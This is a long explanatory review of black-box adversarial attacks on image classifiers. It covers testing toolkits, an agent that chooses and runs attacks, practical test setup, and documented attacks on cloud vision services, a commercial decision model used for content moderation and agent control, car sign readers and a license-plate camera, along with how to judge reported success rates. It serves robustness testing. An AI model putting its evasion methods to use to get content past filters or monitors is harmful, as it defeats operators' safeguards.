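The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is the safest choice for running the published searches. In June 2026, pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* listed version 1.20.1 as the latest, with about 28,000 downloads in 30 days, some by automated systems. The last code change recorded in OpenTrain AI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* was on December 12, 2025. The documentation still lists MXNet and the first version of TensorFlow, but NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* reports that the previous release dropped both, so older instructions may no longer work.

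ART also has a security flaw. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-31229*, the ART component that runs robustness tests in Kubeflow pipelines loads model files without a standard safety restriction, so a malicious file could run any code on the tester's machine. The flaw affects versions up to 1.20.1, so testers should load only files they trust and run the tests on an isolated machine.

Foolbox's latest release, 3.3.4, dates from March 4, 2024, according to PyUp, and was still current at the start of December 2026. Its developers say they test with PyTorch 1.10.1, from 2021. Counterfit has probably been dormant for longer. Ecosyste.ms data from March 2025 puts its last code change on October 4, 2023. A few months after that change, Microsoft (2024) said that Counterfit was still valuable for traditional models but did not meet its needs for generative AI, and released a separate toolkit, PyRIT.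 Arsenal's last recorded change was in August 2023, and Ecosyste.ms lists it among the plug-ins that the CALDERA team does not maintain.

DeepXplore, DeepTest and TensorFuzz were research prototypes, written for the frameworks of their time. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), from the software company Kitware, is a more practical option for testing everyday changes to images. Its first stable release, *v1.0.0*, has 27 kinds of change, including haze, water droplets, lens distortion and several sorts of blur. NRTK steps through the settings in a fixed order, like the grid search of Engstrom and colleagues, and does not use the model's outputs to choose the next one. NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) recommends the toolkit for early screening and for comparing models, but not for certification or precise predictions of performance in the field. It also warns that adding blur and then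 noise may not match what a camera records when both occur together.

For pixel attacks, IBM's Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART) packages a selection of ART's methods for people who test models for the US Department of Defense. It also adds guides and an interface that needs little programming.

### Agents that choose and run the attacks

All these tools leave the tester to choose an attack and set it up. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that takes over much of this work. All three work at Dreadnode, an AI security company, and Dheekonda helped create Counterfit. The tester types a request in plain language, and a language model chooses an attack, writes a Python script, runs it and reports the results. The tester can then ask for a different attack without describing the target again.

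The framework has more than 45 attacks, most of them for language models. Its four attacks on classifiers are SimBA, NES, ZOO and HopSkipJump, all of which predate 2020. An agent limited to these would need far more queries than the best current methods do. It must also choose an attack that suits the target's output, since only HopSkipJump works from labels alone.

Dheekonda and colleagues say the agent reduces weeks of work to hours, but their only case study tested a language model, so the time it would save on an image classifier is unknown. They acknowledge that the agent can misunderstand a request or choose a poor strategy, and they did not compare its choices with an expert's. The operator should read the script before trusting the result, because a script with the wrong pixel range can run without an error message and still produce a convincing report.

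### Setting up a test of one's own classifier

A tester needs permission from the model's owner and, if the model runs on rented servers, from the company that hosts it. Testing a separate copy of the model is best because it keeps thousands of strange images from slowing down the real service or ending up in its training data.

#### Wrapping the prediction function

The wrapper must prepare pictures exactly as the real system does and return the answers in the form the attack requires. *Using Microsoft Counterfit to create adversarial examples for Husky AI*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a test of a homemade classifier that returned only its confidence that a picture showed a husky. Counterfit required a score for each class, so the wrapper returned both that confidence and one minus it. A picture of a plush rabbit, for example, got 0.02 for "husky" and 0.98 for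 "not husky".

The same author had trouble with the order of the numbers in a picture. Some programs store the red, green and blue values of each pixel together, while others store all the red values first, then all the green, then all the blue. Two pixels stored the first way are r₁ g₁ b₁ r₂ g₂ b₂. A program that reads them in the second order takes r₁ and g₁ as the two red values, b₁ and r₂ as the green ones, and g₂ and b₂ as the blue ones. The picture turns into colored noise, and the classifier misclassifies it even without an attack.

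Pixel ranges cause subtler mistakes. An example in the HEART documentation uses a model that expects values from 0 to 1, so it sets the pixel range to 0 to 255 and has the wrapper divide every value by 255. If the tester's own code also divides by 255, a white pixel reaches the model as 0.004 and the whole picture is almost black.

Many ImageNet models also subtract each color's average and divide by its standard deviation, which is about 0.229 for red. If the attack works on the resulting values, a cap of 0.05 allows a change of only 0.011 in the original red values. The real limit for red would then be less than a quarter of the reported one, and the model would look safer than it is. The wrapper should therefore accept ordinary pixel values and do all the preparation, including any resizing, after the attack changes them.

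#### Choosing the pictures

The tester should draw pictures at random from a set the model did not see in training, send each one through the wrapper, and keep those the model classifies correctly. The accuracy at this stage also tests the wrapper. If the model normally gets 76 percent right and now gets 40 percent, the wrapper is probably faulty. Foolbox's example includes this check in the run itself. It tries eight caps, from 0 to 1, on pictures whose values also run from 0 to 1, and any "success" with a cap of 0 is a picture the model already got wrong.

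#### Fixing the alterations and the budgets

The tester should choose the transformation family, the perturbation budget and the query budget before seeing any results. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to loosen them until the attack succeeds. The family should contain only transformations that don't change the correct answer. Counterfit's list includes flipping an image vertically, which is harmless for most satellite photographs but can make a handwritten 2 look like a 5. It also includes shuffling the pixels, which may leave an image with no correct answer.

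The name of HopSkipJump's maximum-evaluations setting can be misleading, because it limits the probes in a single round rather than in the whole attack. In the Husky AI test, the default settings were 50 rounds, 100 probes in the first round and a maximum of 1,000 evaluations. Later rounds use more probes, but the last uses only 707, so the limit never takes effect. Over 50 rounds, the attack sends about 23,900 probes per picture, plus the queries it uses to find the boundary. To limit the total number of queries, the wrapper has to count the pictures it sends and stop when it reaches the limit.

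#### Running the search and logging it

A trial on five pictures will reveal most setup errors and show how long the full run will take. At 23,900 queries each, 200 pictures need almost 4.8 million queries, which takes more than a day at 50 per second. Failures during a long run can also be mistaken for results. A wrapper might count a timeout as a wrong answer and record a successful attack, or the attack might crash and leave the picture marked as resistant. Some of ART's attacks crashed when Embrace The Red ran them. The tester should record timeouts and crashes separately and rerun those pictures.

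The log should contain every picture sent, the full response, the time, the model version and the random seed, which is the number that makes the attack's random choices repeatable. Each picture should count as one query, because a single call to the service may carry 100 pictures. If a wrapper stores answers and reuses them for repeated pictures, the log should include a separate count of the queries that reached the model. If the operator updates the model during the run, testers can use the log to tell which version produced each result.

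#### Rechecking the successes

The tester should save each successful picture in the format that the real system accepts, load it again and send it through the normal route. Some misclassifications will disappear, because the search uses fractional brightness values while an ordinary image file stores whole levels from 0 to 255. One of the caps on changes in Foolbox's example is 0.001, about a quarter of a level. If the original came from an ordinary file, rounding changes that small to the nearest level restores it exactly. JPEG compression can erase larger changes too.

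The tester should also measure the saved picture against the original again, because a mistake in the pixel range can let an attack exceed its budget unnoticed. Embrace The Red's attack made the model label the plush rabbit a "husky", but the author noted that the picture had changed a great deal. Measuring that change would show whether it is within the agreed limit. A person who has not seen the model's answer should then confirm that the original label still applies.

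## Have systems in actual use been fooled?

Systems in actual use have been fooled in tests. Researchers have made commercial image services return wrong answers since at least 2016, and in 2024 a group reported hiding a stop sign from the camera of a car on sale in the United States. Like the Azure exercise, these tests were all meant to show that an error was possible, and the people who ran them reported no accident, theft or other loss. The lack of reported losses is weak evidence about how often real attackers use the method, because someone who gets a banned picture past a filter has no reason to say so publicly, and the operator may never notice.

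### Early tests on cloud services

The simplest of the early tests varied only the density of the noise added to a picture. On April 7, 2017, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran added impulse noise to pictures and submitted them to the demonstration page of Google Cloud Vision (*Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, 2017). Impulse noise of density p replaces each value in a picture with probability p, setting it to the darkest or the brightest level with equal chance. Hosseini and colleagues raised the density from 5 percent in steps of 5 percentage points until the service returned completely different labels.

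In a 2017 test on 100 ImageNet pictures, random noise changed the labels from Google's Vision API at an average density of 14.25 percent, and at 35 percent it worked on every picture. The top label for a teapot became "Biology", and for an airplane "Bird". On 40 portraits, the service stopped finding a face at an average density of 23.8 percent. Because the noise was random and easy to see, the test measures how the service handled bad pictures more than what a search can find. An ordinary noise filter restored most of the original labels. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) described the service as more robust than before, but rotated pictures still drew false or inconsistent labels.

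Getting one particular wrong label with a less visible change requires a systematic search. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, ran the top-scores version of their NES attack on Google Cloud Vision. The service was hard to attack because Google published no full list of its labels, the number of labels varied from picture to picture, and the scores were not probabilities. Starting from a photograph of a dog, the attack produced a picture that looked like two skiers on a snowy slope, with no pixel value more than 0.1 away from the original ski photograph. The service labeled it "dog" with a score of 91 percent. Most of the other labels, such as "snow" and "winter", still fitted the scene.

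That was a single picture, and Ilyas and colleagues gave no success rate for the service. On Inception-v3, given only the top class and its score, the same method succeeded on 93.6 percent of 1,000 pictures with a median of 49,624 queries. Given only the label, it succeeded on 90 percent of 100 pictures, but the median rose to 2.7 million queries. Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one of its models at the time, so 2.7 million queries would have cost about $6,500 or more.

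*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports a test of Clarifai's models on 200 images, which were made using public substitute models and each meant to produce a chosen wrong label. Clarifai misclassified a large proportion of them, but according to Ilyas and colleagues, only 18 percent produced the intended label, even when the images were made using a group of models.

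Brendel and colleagues ran their search directly on two Clarifai models, one that recognized more than 500 brands and another that recognized more than 10,000 celebrities. Both models returned scores, but their Boundary Attack used only the top name. They show five misclassified pictures for each model and again give no success rate. The Clarifai models were harder to fool than research networks. On VGG-19, the typical change to a pixel value was about a seventh of a brightness level, out of 255. On most of the Clarifai pictures it was roughly 8 to 25 levels, which left slightly noticeable noise on some of them.

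Guo and colleagues also demonstrated SimBA on Google Cloud Vision, but the best-documented gain in efficiency came from Juuti, Atli and Asokan's *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019). Their method, PRISM, also begins with a picture of the chosen class and moves it towards the original. It uses a group of public models to choose the direction of each change and queries the target only to check the result. They got the service to label the same photograph of skiers "Canidae", the dog family, in about 500 queries, compared with the roughly 20,000 they estimated Ilyas and colleagues had needed. At 2019 prices, the cost of one picture fell from about $26 to $0.60.

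Both numbers come from one photograph, and the larger is an estimate based on the number of steps in the earlier search. The service had also changed in between. By March 2019 the original skier picture no longer fooled it, and the task kept getting harder that year. In January, about 400 queries were enough with a cap of 0.05 per value, but in May it took about 500 even with a looser cap of 0.1. The method therefore probably improved more than the two numbers show.

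PRISM's substitutes were a poor guide to Google's model, which had private training data and different labels. On four research networks that shared the substitutes' labels, a strategy guided the same way needed an average of only 28 to 107 queries per success. These tests are at least seven years old, and Google was already retraining its model during them, so they are weak evidence about either company's current service.

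### A commercial decision model in 2026

*VisualJevBench* (Zeng, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much larger test of a current product, Jev 1.14.0, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI. The test used the model's public interface. Jev is a typed decision model, which returns an answer in a fixed format instead of writing text. Other researchers have used it to moderate content and to control AI agents.

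The benchmark has 800 pictures from eight scenarios, including retail and agriculture. Each picture comes with four questions, one for each format that Jev offers, which makes 3,200 questions:

- Yes or no: Jev returns the probability that a statement about the picture is true.
- Multiple choice: it returns a probability for each option.
- Score: it rates something in the picture on a scale.
- Box: it draws a rectangle around the object that the question names.

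Zeng and colleagues altered the pictures in four ways. They added misleading text. They added false evidence, such as arrows, icons or patches of color that suggest a wrong answer. They put distracting marks, such as circles or translucent overlays, on the wrong object. They also rotated the pictures, mirrored them or changed their perspective. The original answer had to remain correct, and the evidence for it had to remain visible. A limit on pixel changes would make no sense here because a person can see all of these alterations at a glance. When a rotation moved an object, the researchers moved the correct box with it.

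#### How the search works

Each kind of change has a handful of settings, such as a mark's size or a rotation's angle. The search, called Adaptive Black-Box Parameter Search, works on one picture and one kind of change at a time:

1. Apply several predefined combinations of settings to the original picture and query Jev with each result.
2. Record which questions Jev now gets wrong and, for the rest, how close it came to a wrong answer.
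3. Rank the combinations by the number of newly wrong answers. Use the average closeness to break ties.
4. Make new combinations from the best ones. The search may change one setting, change two related settings together, or recombine the settings of two good candidates. It also tries some combinations far from anything tested so far.
5. Apply each new combination to the original picture, discard any result that would change the correct answer, and query the rest.
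6. Repeat until the search meets its stopping rule or uses up its query budget.

An error counts only if Jev gives a wrong answer at least twice in up to three tries with the same picture, because its answers sometimes vary without any attack. On unaltered pictures, fewer than 2 percent of answers flipped, except for boxes, where fewer than 5 percent did.

The measure of closeness depends on the format. For yes-or-no questions it is the probability of the wrong answer, and for multiple choice it is one minus the probability of the correct option. For scores, where any value v between l and h counts as correct, it is

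min(1, |2v − l − h| / (h − l))

If the accepted range is 3 to 5, a score of 4 gives 0, a score of 4.5 gives 0.5, and a score of 5 or more gives 1. For boxes, the measure is one minus the overlap, where the overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two 10-by-10 squares, one shifted sideways by 5, share an area of 50 and cover 150, so the measure is 1 − 50/150, or about 0.67. All four measures serve the same purpose as the margin in a pixel search.

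#### Fixed and searched changes

The attack success rate here is the share of questions that Jev answered correctly on the original picture and wrongly on the altered one. "Fixed" means the researchers used settings chosen without any search.

| Question format | Fixed (%) | Searched (%) | Most effective change after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 34.9 | 44.8 | distracting marks, 47.0% |
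| Multiple choice | 38.4 | 54.9 | false evidence, 59.6% |
| Score | 38.0 | 51.3 | misleading text, 59.4% |
| Box | 33.2 | 52.0 | geometric changes, 69.6% |

The searched figures include every success of the fixed settings, so they could not have been lower, but the gains of 10 to 19 points are still substantial. The first column may be more worrying for an operator, because changes not tuned to the picture already overturned more than a third of Jev's correct answers.

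Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of the search one at a time, under the same query budget:

| Version of the search | Average success (%) | Queries per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 50.8 | 7.2 |
| No exploration of distant settings | 45.3 | 10.5 |
| No paired changes or recombination | 42.7 | 11.4 |
| No closeness measure | 38.6 | 13.6 |

The fixed settings average 36.1 percent over the four formats, so searching without the closeness measure was barely better than not searching. It also used nearly twice as many queries as the full search, which probably needs fewer because it can stop sooner on pictures where it succeeds.

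The search averaged 7.2 queries, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that pixel attacks have needed on commercial services. Confirming a single error takes at least two queries, so the search can have tried only a few combinations on a typical picture. It needed so few because each change has only a handful of settings and can be as visible as the tester likes, and because any wrong answer counts as a success.

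#### Reusing the settings

Zeng and colleagues tested whether an attacker could search once and then reuse the result. For each kind of change, they chose the combination of settings that worked best on a set of training pictures, then applied it to new pictures without searching again. Fixed rules adapted the change to each picture without feedback from Jev. On average, 33.15 percent of the attacks succeeded.

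The next table averages the results over the four question formats.

| Kind of change | Fixed, no search (%) | Searched for each picture (%) | Frozen settings, new pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading text | 38.6 | 51.9 | 20.6 |
| False evidence | 34.4 | 47.7 | 27.8 |
| Distracting marks | 37.4 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
| Geometric changes | 34.1 | 50.7 | 40.9 |

Text and false evidence have to suit the picture and the question, which may be why they did poorly once frozen. Circling the wrong object or tilting the picture depends much less on the content. Overall, the frozen settings averaged 33.15 percent, slightly below the 36.1 percent that the fixed ones reached without a search, though the new pictures may have been harder, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. One set of changes can therefore work on many pictures, but this result is poor evidence that searching for that set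 was worthwhile.

In one exception, 73.0 percent of the multiple-choice attacks with frozen distracting marks succeeded, against 58.2 percent when the tool searched separately for each picture. A separate search could have found the same settings, so either the searches stopped too early on many pictures or the new pictures were easier. If the searches stopped too early, their success rates understate how often Jev can be fooled.

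Zeng and colleagues also took settings found in one scenario and used them in the other seven. Geometric changes transferred best, with an average success rate of 40.1 percent. Success depended far more on the scenario attacked than on the one the settings came from. The rate was between 67.7 and 75.1 percent on retail pictures and between 19.8 and 21.0 percent on agricultural pictures, whatever the source.

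#### Six filters

The researchers then passed the successful pictures through six filters that an operator might put in front of the model. Two are designed to detect unsafe or offensive content, which a misleading arrow does not contain, and they stopped fewer than 9 percent of the attacks on average. The other four alter every picture before it reaches the model, by JPEG compression, resizing, reducing the number of colors, or median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighborhood. These stopped between 17.8 and 28.0 percent.

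Median filtering worked best, but it turned 13.9 percent of Jev's correct box answers into wrong ones. These filters remove fine noise, but large lettering and rotations easily survive them. The search also could not adapt to the filters, so they would probably be even less effective against an attacker who knew about them.

#### Other models

Zeng and colleagues ran the same test on eight other typed decision models. On multiple choice, the search succeeded 31.2 to 53.5 percent of the time, so Jev, at 54.9 percent, was the easiest to fool. With misleading text, the search overturned 99.0 percent of the correct yes-or-no answers for two of the others, SubQ Snap 1.2 and Drex Max v1.1. The highest figure, 100 percent for geometric changes to box questions on Amos 1 Large, deserves less weight. Several of that model's box percentages are exact fourteenths, such as 78.6 and 85.7, which suggests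 that it had answered very few box questions correctly before the changes.

None of these rates applies directly to the general multimodal models behind chat assistants, which accept images and answer in free text. Zeng and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that found related weaknesses in vision-language models. Qraitem and colleagues disrupted the models by laying text, logos and other graphics over pictures. Hwang and colleagues altered pictures that models were judging, which raised the scores the models gave. Both studies support the idea that visible additions can mislead a general model, but Zeng and colleagues quote no success rates from them, and developers have replaced the leading models more than once since then.

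### What a camera adds

Someone who uploads an image file controls every pixel that reaches the model, which isn't possible with a sticker on a road sign. The camera may be 5 or 50 meters from the sign, off to one side, or facing into the sun. Fine detail disappears at a distance, and a printer cannot reproduce every color.

A search can prepare for this by simulating the conditions and averaging the margin over them:

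L(δ) = (1/n) Σᵢ g(tᵢ(x + δ))

Here g is the margin, δ is the change to the picture x, and each tᵢ simulates one viewing condition, such as a smaller, tilted or darker view. The tool keeps changes that lower the average margin. Each condition needs its own query, so averaging over ten conditions takes ten times as many queries. This is largely why the earlier NES test with rotated pictures needed millions of queries.

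A good average does not guarantee an error in every condition. Suppose a tool compares two patterns at three distances:

| Pattern | Margin when near | Halfway | Far away | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.40 | −0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| B | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.05 |

Pattern A has the better average, but the model still classifies it correctly from far away. Pattern B causes an error at all three distances. If a single correct reading is enough to defeat the attack, B is the better choice, and the tool should rank patterns by their result in the worst condition instead of their average.

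### Traffic signs and four cars

An attacker targeting a car on the road gets no confidence scores and has few chances to test a pattern, so attacks on traffic-sign readers usually rely on transfer. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a paper for the NDSS 2025 security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested such attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The cars came from popular brands, but the researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to say which result belonged to which car.

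The researchers reproduced three published methods for making stickers that hide a sign from a detector, and ran each on two public substitute models, which gave six stickers for each kind of sign. Of the four cars, one could read only stop signs, two could read only 25-mph speed limit signs, and one could read both. Testing six stickers on each of these five pairs of car and sign made 30 combinations. The researchers tested each combination three times, driving at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. The cars recognized the unaltered signs every time.

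Only two of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67 percent. Both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 percent for attacks transferred from one model to another. One of those papers had also reported success against a commercial car, but its method failed on all four cars tested here.

Three runs are too few to rule out that a sticker works some of the time. A sticker that worked on 60 percent of runs would still fail all three about 1 time in 16. But it is unlikely that many of the 28 failures came from such stickers.

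Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs helps explain the low rate. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work during the whole approach, because the car remembers the sign after one correct reading. If the sticker has an independent 90 percent chance of working in each of ten stretches of road, it works in all ten 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Memory helps an attacker who uses a fake sign, because the car has to be fooled only once. If the fake has a 10 percent chance of fooling the car in each stretch, it succeeds at least once 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

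When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results with memory taken into account, some attacks with reported success rates of about 50 to 90 percent fell to 6.6 percent or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model. Memory is therefore an obstacle, but it does not explain the pattern in their road tests, because the only car the stickers fooled remembered stop signs and the only car without a memory resisted all six stickers. A simpler explanation is that most of the stickers did not transfer to the cars' models.

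The tests measured only whether the right sign appeared on the car's display, not whether a car would have driven through a junction or a driver would have missed the sign. They did not cover rain, darkness or normal road speeds. The researchers reported the two successful attacks to the manufacturer. They did not try a search that used feedback from the car itself, which might do better than these stickers.

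### A wrapped car and a license-plate camera

The vehicle-pattern demonstration of August 2026 got much more publicity but is supported by much weaker evidence. Flock Safety sells cameras that read license plates and record details such as a vehicle's make and color. At the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, Bill Swearingen, who runs the noRecognition project, worked with the video producer Donut Media to cover a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drive it past one of these cameras.

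The pattern came from an automated search. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) explains that Swearingen's software tries a pattern on a detection program, changes it if the program still finds the object, and learns from the failures. Swearingen says he has run about 31 million tests and that the software has produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried, including some found in systems associated with Flock. According to TechSpot, the search ran on open programs, so the test on the camera at Def Con checked whether a pattern developed on those programs would also work on a system not used in the search.

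According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026), the camera recorded the car but apparently did not classify it as a car. Carscoops noted that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (September 2026) describes Donut Media's tests in more detail. The camera was more than 90 percent confident that the unwrapped car was a vehicle. When only the body was wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and the pattern at times seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked part of the driver's view. Carscoops also noted that the finished car was extremely easy for a person to spot.

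Neither article gives the number of passes, a success rate, or results for other distances, speeds or kinds of light. Swearingen also has a financial interest in the outcome. He sells patterned clothing through a Kickstarter campaign that had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the pattern. Windows are a large part of what makes a car recognizable, and covering them in any material might have lowered the camera's confidence. Driving the same car past the same camera in plain vinyl, with the windows also covered, would test this, but neither article mentions such a run.

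## How should a reported success rate be read?

The license-plate demonstration came without a success rate. Most research papers give one, but the researchers decide which pictures count and what qualifies as a success, and those decisions can change the number a great deal. Before relying on a rate, a reader needs to know:

- which pictures were eligible, and whether any that the model already got wrong counted as successes
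- the perturbation budget and the query budget
- the feedback that the tool received
- how the study counted failures, and whether its average number of queries includes them
- whether the correct label survived

### What the failures cost

Song and colleagues' ResNet-50 results show why a success rate should be read alongside the number of queries. Adversarial Scenario Attack (ASA), which edits the scene, succeeded on 94.1 percent of pictures with an average of 9.10 queries. MCGAttack, which trains on substitute models beforehand, succeeded on 82.6 percent with less than half as many queries, an average of 4.16.

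Both averages leave out the failures, and a failed search could use up to 100 queries. If every failure used all 100, the average cost per picture would be:

MCGAttack: 0.826 × 4.16 + 0.174 × 100 ≈ 20.8

ASA: 0.941 × 9.10 + 0.059 × 100 ≈ 14.5

ASA now uses fewer queries than MCGAttack, because about 17 of MCGAttack's 20.8 queries go to pictures on which it fails. The exact length of a failed search doesn't matter much, since ASA uses fewer queries as long as a failed search takes more than about 45.

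An average over all pictures can also be the wrong measure. Someone with hundreds of banned pictures who needs to get only one past a filter could give up on each after ten queries, and MCGAttack might then do better. A graph of the success rate against the number of queries would cover both cases.

Song and colleagues started with 1,000 pictures but do not state which of them counted toward the success rates. If all 1,000 had counted, every rate would be a multiple of 0.1 percent, so MCGAttack's rate of 82.62 percent on the ResNet-50 would be impossible. The ResNet-50 rates for all five methods match whole numbers of successes out of 932, with 770 for MCGAttack and 877 for ASA. The other 68 pictures are probably ones that the ResNet-50 misclassified before any attack.

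Leaving them out was the right choice, because counting them as successes would have raised the rates of weak attacks most. ASA's rate would have risen only from 94.1 to 94.5 percent, but the rate for AdvFlow, the weakest method, would have risen from 18.6 to 24.1 percent.

### What counts as a success

*How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack called ECLIPSE and tested whether the attack's images still worked after JPEG compression. The paper's conclusion gives success rates of 89 percent for ECLIPSE and 27 percent for Square Attack, counting an image as a success if its score for the wrong class fell by less than 0.3.

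That test is loose because ECLIPSE stops as soon as the score for the wrong class passes 0.5. A picture that finishes at 0.52 and drops to 0.25 may no longer fool the model, but it still counts toward the 89 percent. Panebianco and colleagues also report a stricter measure, the share of pictures whose score fell by less than 0.05. Most of ECLIPSE's lead disappears on that measure, where it scored 18.7 percent and Square Attack scored 15.3 percent.

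A low success rate can also mislead, since it may only mean that the search was poor. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe a warning sign they call hardness inversion, in which a model seems to resist a stronger attacker better than a weaker one. An attacker with full access can do everything a black-box attacker can, so full access should never lower the best achievable success rate. The handwritten-digit model that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested is an example, since it resisted a full-access gradient attack far better than it resisted the black-box Square Attack.

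### Unequal comparisons

Papers often compare a new attack with older ones that had fewer resources. Suya and colleagues found this repeatedly in their review of 164 attacks, and they reran one comparison to see how much it mattered. The paper that introduced ODS-RGF gave the new method substitute models and reported that it beat Square Attack, which had none. When Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same substitutes, the resulting hybrid needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF, which overturned the original claim. Methods combining transfer with a search had already been published when the ODS-RGF paper appeared, so it could have included the stronger comparison.

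Gradient attacks have the same problem as black-box attacks. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) complain that each new method beats its predecessors under different settings and with a different number of calls to the model.

Easy tests also hide differences between attacks. When Suya and colleagues ran Square Attack on Inception-v3, it fooled the model on about 35 percent of pictures with its first query. It had received no feedback by then, so those successes are not evidence of how well its search works. Suya and colleagues recommend adding tests with targeted attacks, smaller perturbation budgets and adversarially trained models. Against one adversarially trained model, the best and worst transfer attacks they tested differed by as much as 30 percentage points in success rate. The ranking also changed with the target model. SMIMI-FGSM did best in most of their tests but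 did worse than two other attacks against a second adversarially trained model.

Their own test used 100 ImageNet pictures that all six target models classified correctly. This makes the comparison between models fair, but such pictures are probably harder to attack than average. With only 100 pictures, a measured rate of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a gap of 3 or 4 points between two methods may be due to chance.

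### Queries, steps and hours

Studies of transfer attacks usually run every method for the same number of steps, often ten for untargeted attacks. Suya and colleagues argue against this comparison because attackers care about time and money, and a step can take much longer in one method than in another. In their tests, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after the same number of steps. But it ran nearly twice as fast, and it did better when every method had 30 minutes for each batch of five images.

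They found a similar reversal among label-only searches on Inception-v3. BayesOpt chooses each query using a statistical model of its past results, which takes a lot of computing. It fooled the classifier on more pictures than RayS when few queries were allowed, but RayS fooled it on far more in the same running time. When searches could see all the scores, Square Attack beat the score-based version of BayesOpt on both queries and time.

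ASA was much faster than MCGAttack, so Song and colleagues' two methods rank in the same order by running time as by corrected query count. But running time depends on the hardware, as Suya and colleagues acknowledge. It is most useful when one group runs all the methods on the same machine and also reports the number of queries.

Neither figure includes the attacker's own effort. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked at a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. Both teams relied on their own expertise. The order might well have been different if the teams had been ranked by how long they took.

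### Does the correct label survive?

A tool can also "succeed" by changing what the picture shows. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often this happens. They ran five test generators on handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and ImageNet pictures, and collected only pictures that the model had supposedly misclassified. They recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site, and two of them judged what each picture showed.

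A picture is valid if people can recognize it as belonging to the task, for example as some digit. It keeps its label if people still see the original digit. The table gives the percentage of pictures that were valid and, among those, the percentage that kept their label. It excludes pictures on which two judges disagreed.

| Generator | Digits: valid | Digits: label kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept |
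|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 | 92 | 77 | 79 |
| DLFuzz | 100 | 99 | 96 | 50 |
| Sinvad | 100 | 58 | 90 | 9 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 | 54 | 81 | 46 |
| DeepJanus | 100 | 93 | 61 | 9 |

DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal code from which a generative network generates an image, and DeepJanus alters a digit's outline. The generative methods produced convincing images, but often of a different digit.

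The most striking case is Sinvad's test on house numbers. It produced 100 pictures, all of which the model misread if the correct answer was still 5. The judges agreed on whether 74 were valid, and accepted 67 of those. Only 9 percent of the 67, or about six pictures, still showed a 5, so people confirmed about six of the 100 reported errors. The model may have been right about many of the others, since "1" is the correct answer for a picture that started as a 5 but now shows a 1.

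The low figure for DLFuzz on house numbers is harder to interpret, because DLFuzz adds only slight noise. House-number photographs are small and sometimes include parts of neighboring digits, so people may have had trouble with some of the originals too. Showing the judges unaltered pictures would have revealed whether they did. The study was also narrow, since every digit started as a 5 and every ImageNet picture as a pizza, with only 20 ImageNet pictures per tool. All 20 pizzas from Feature Perturbations kept their label, but with so few pictures the true share of changed labels could be as high as 14 percent.

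### How visible are the changes?

People can notice that an image has been altered even when its original label still fits. Panebianco and colleagues showed 127 people a mix of unaltered and attacked pictures and asked them to rate how altered each one looked, from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very much visible). Every attack could change each pixel by at most 0.05. The table shows how often people chose one of the two lowest ratings.

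| Attack | Rated unaltered or slightly altered (%) |
|---|---|
| SimBA with smooth patterns | 82.3 |
| ECLIPSE | 62.6 |
| SimBA | 27.2 |
| Square Attack | 8.9 |

Changes within the same perturbation budget can therefore range from ones hardly anyone notices to ones nearly everyone notices. Square Attack's low score is unsurprising because it adds blocks and stripes to the image. It is fast partly because it makes changes that people can see.

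The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, since it was the same among people with and without a scientific background. But the researchers told everyone to look for alterations, which a busy moderator might not do. People who had never heard of adversarial examples gave higher ratings to everything, including the unaltered pictures. The researchers recruited through student mailing lists and social media, and think most respondents were under 30.

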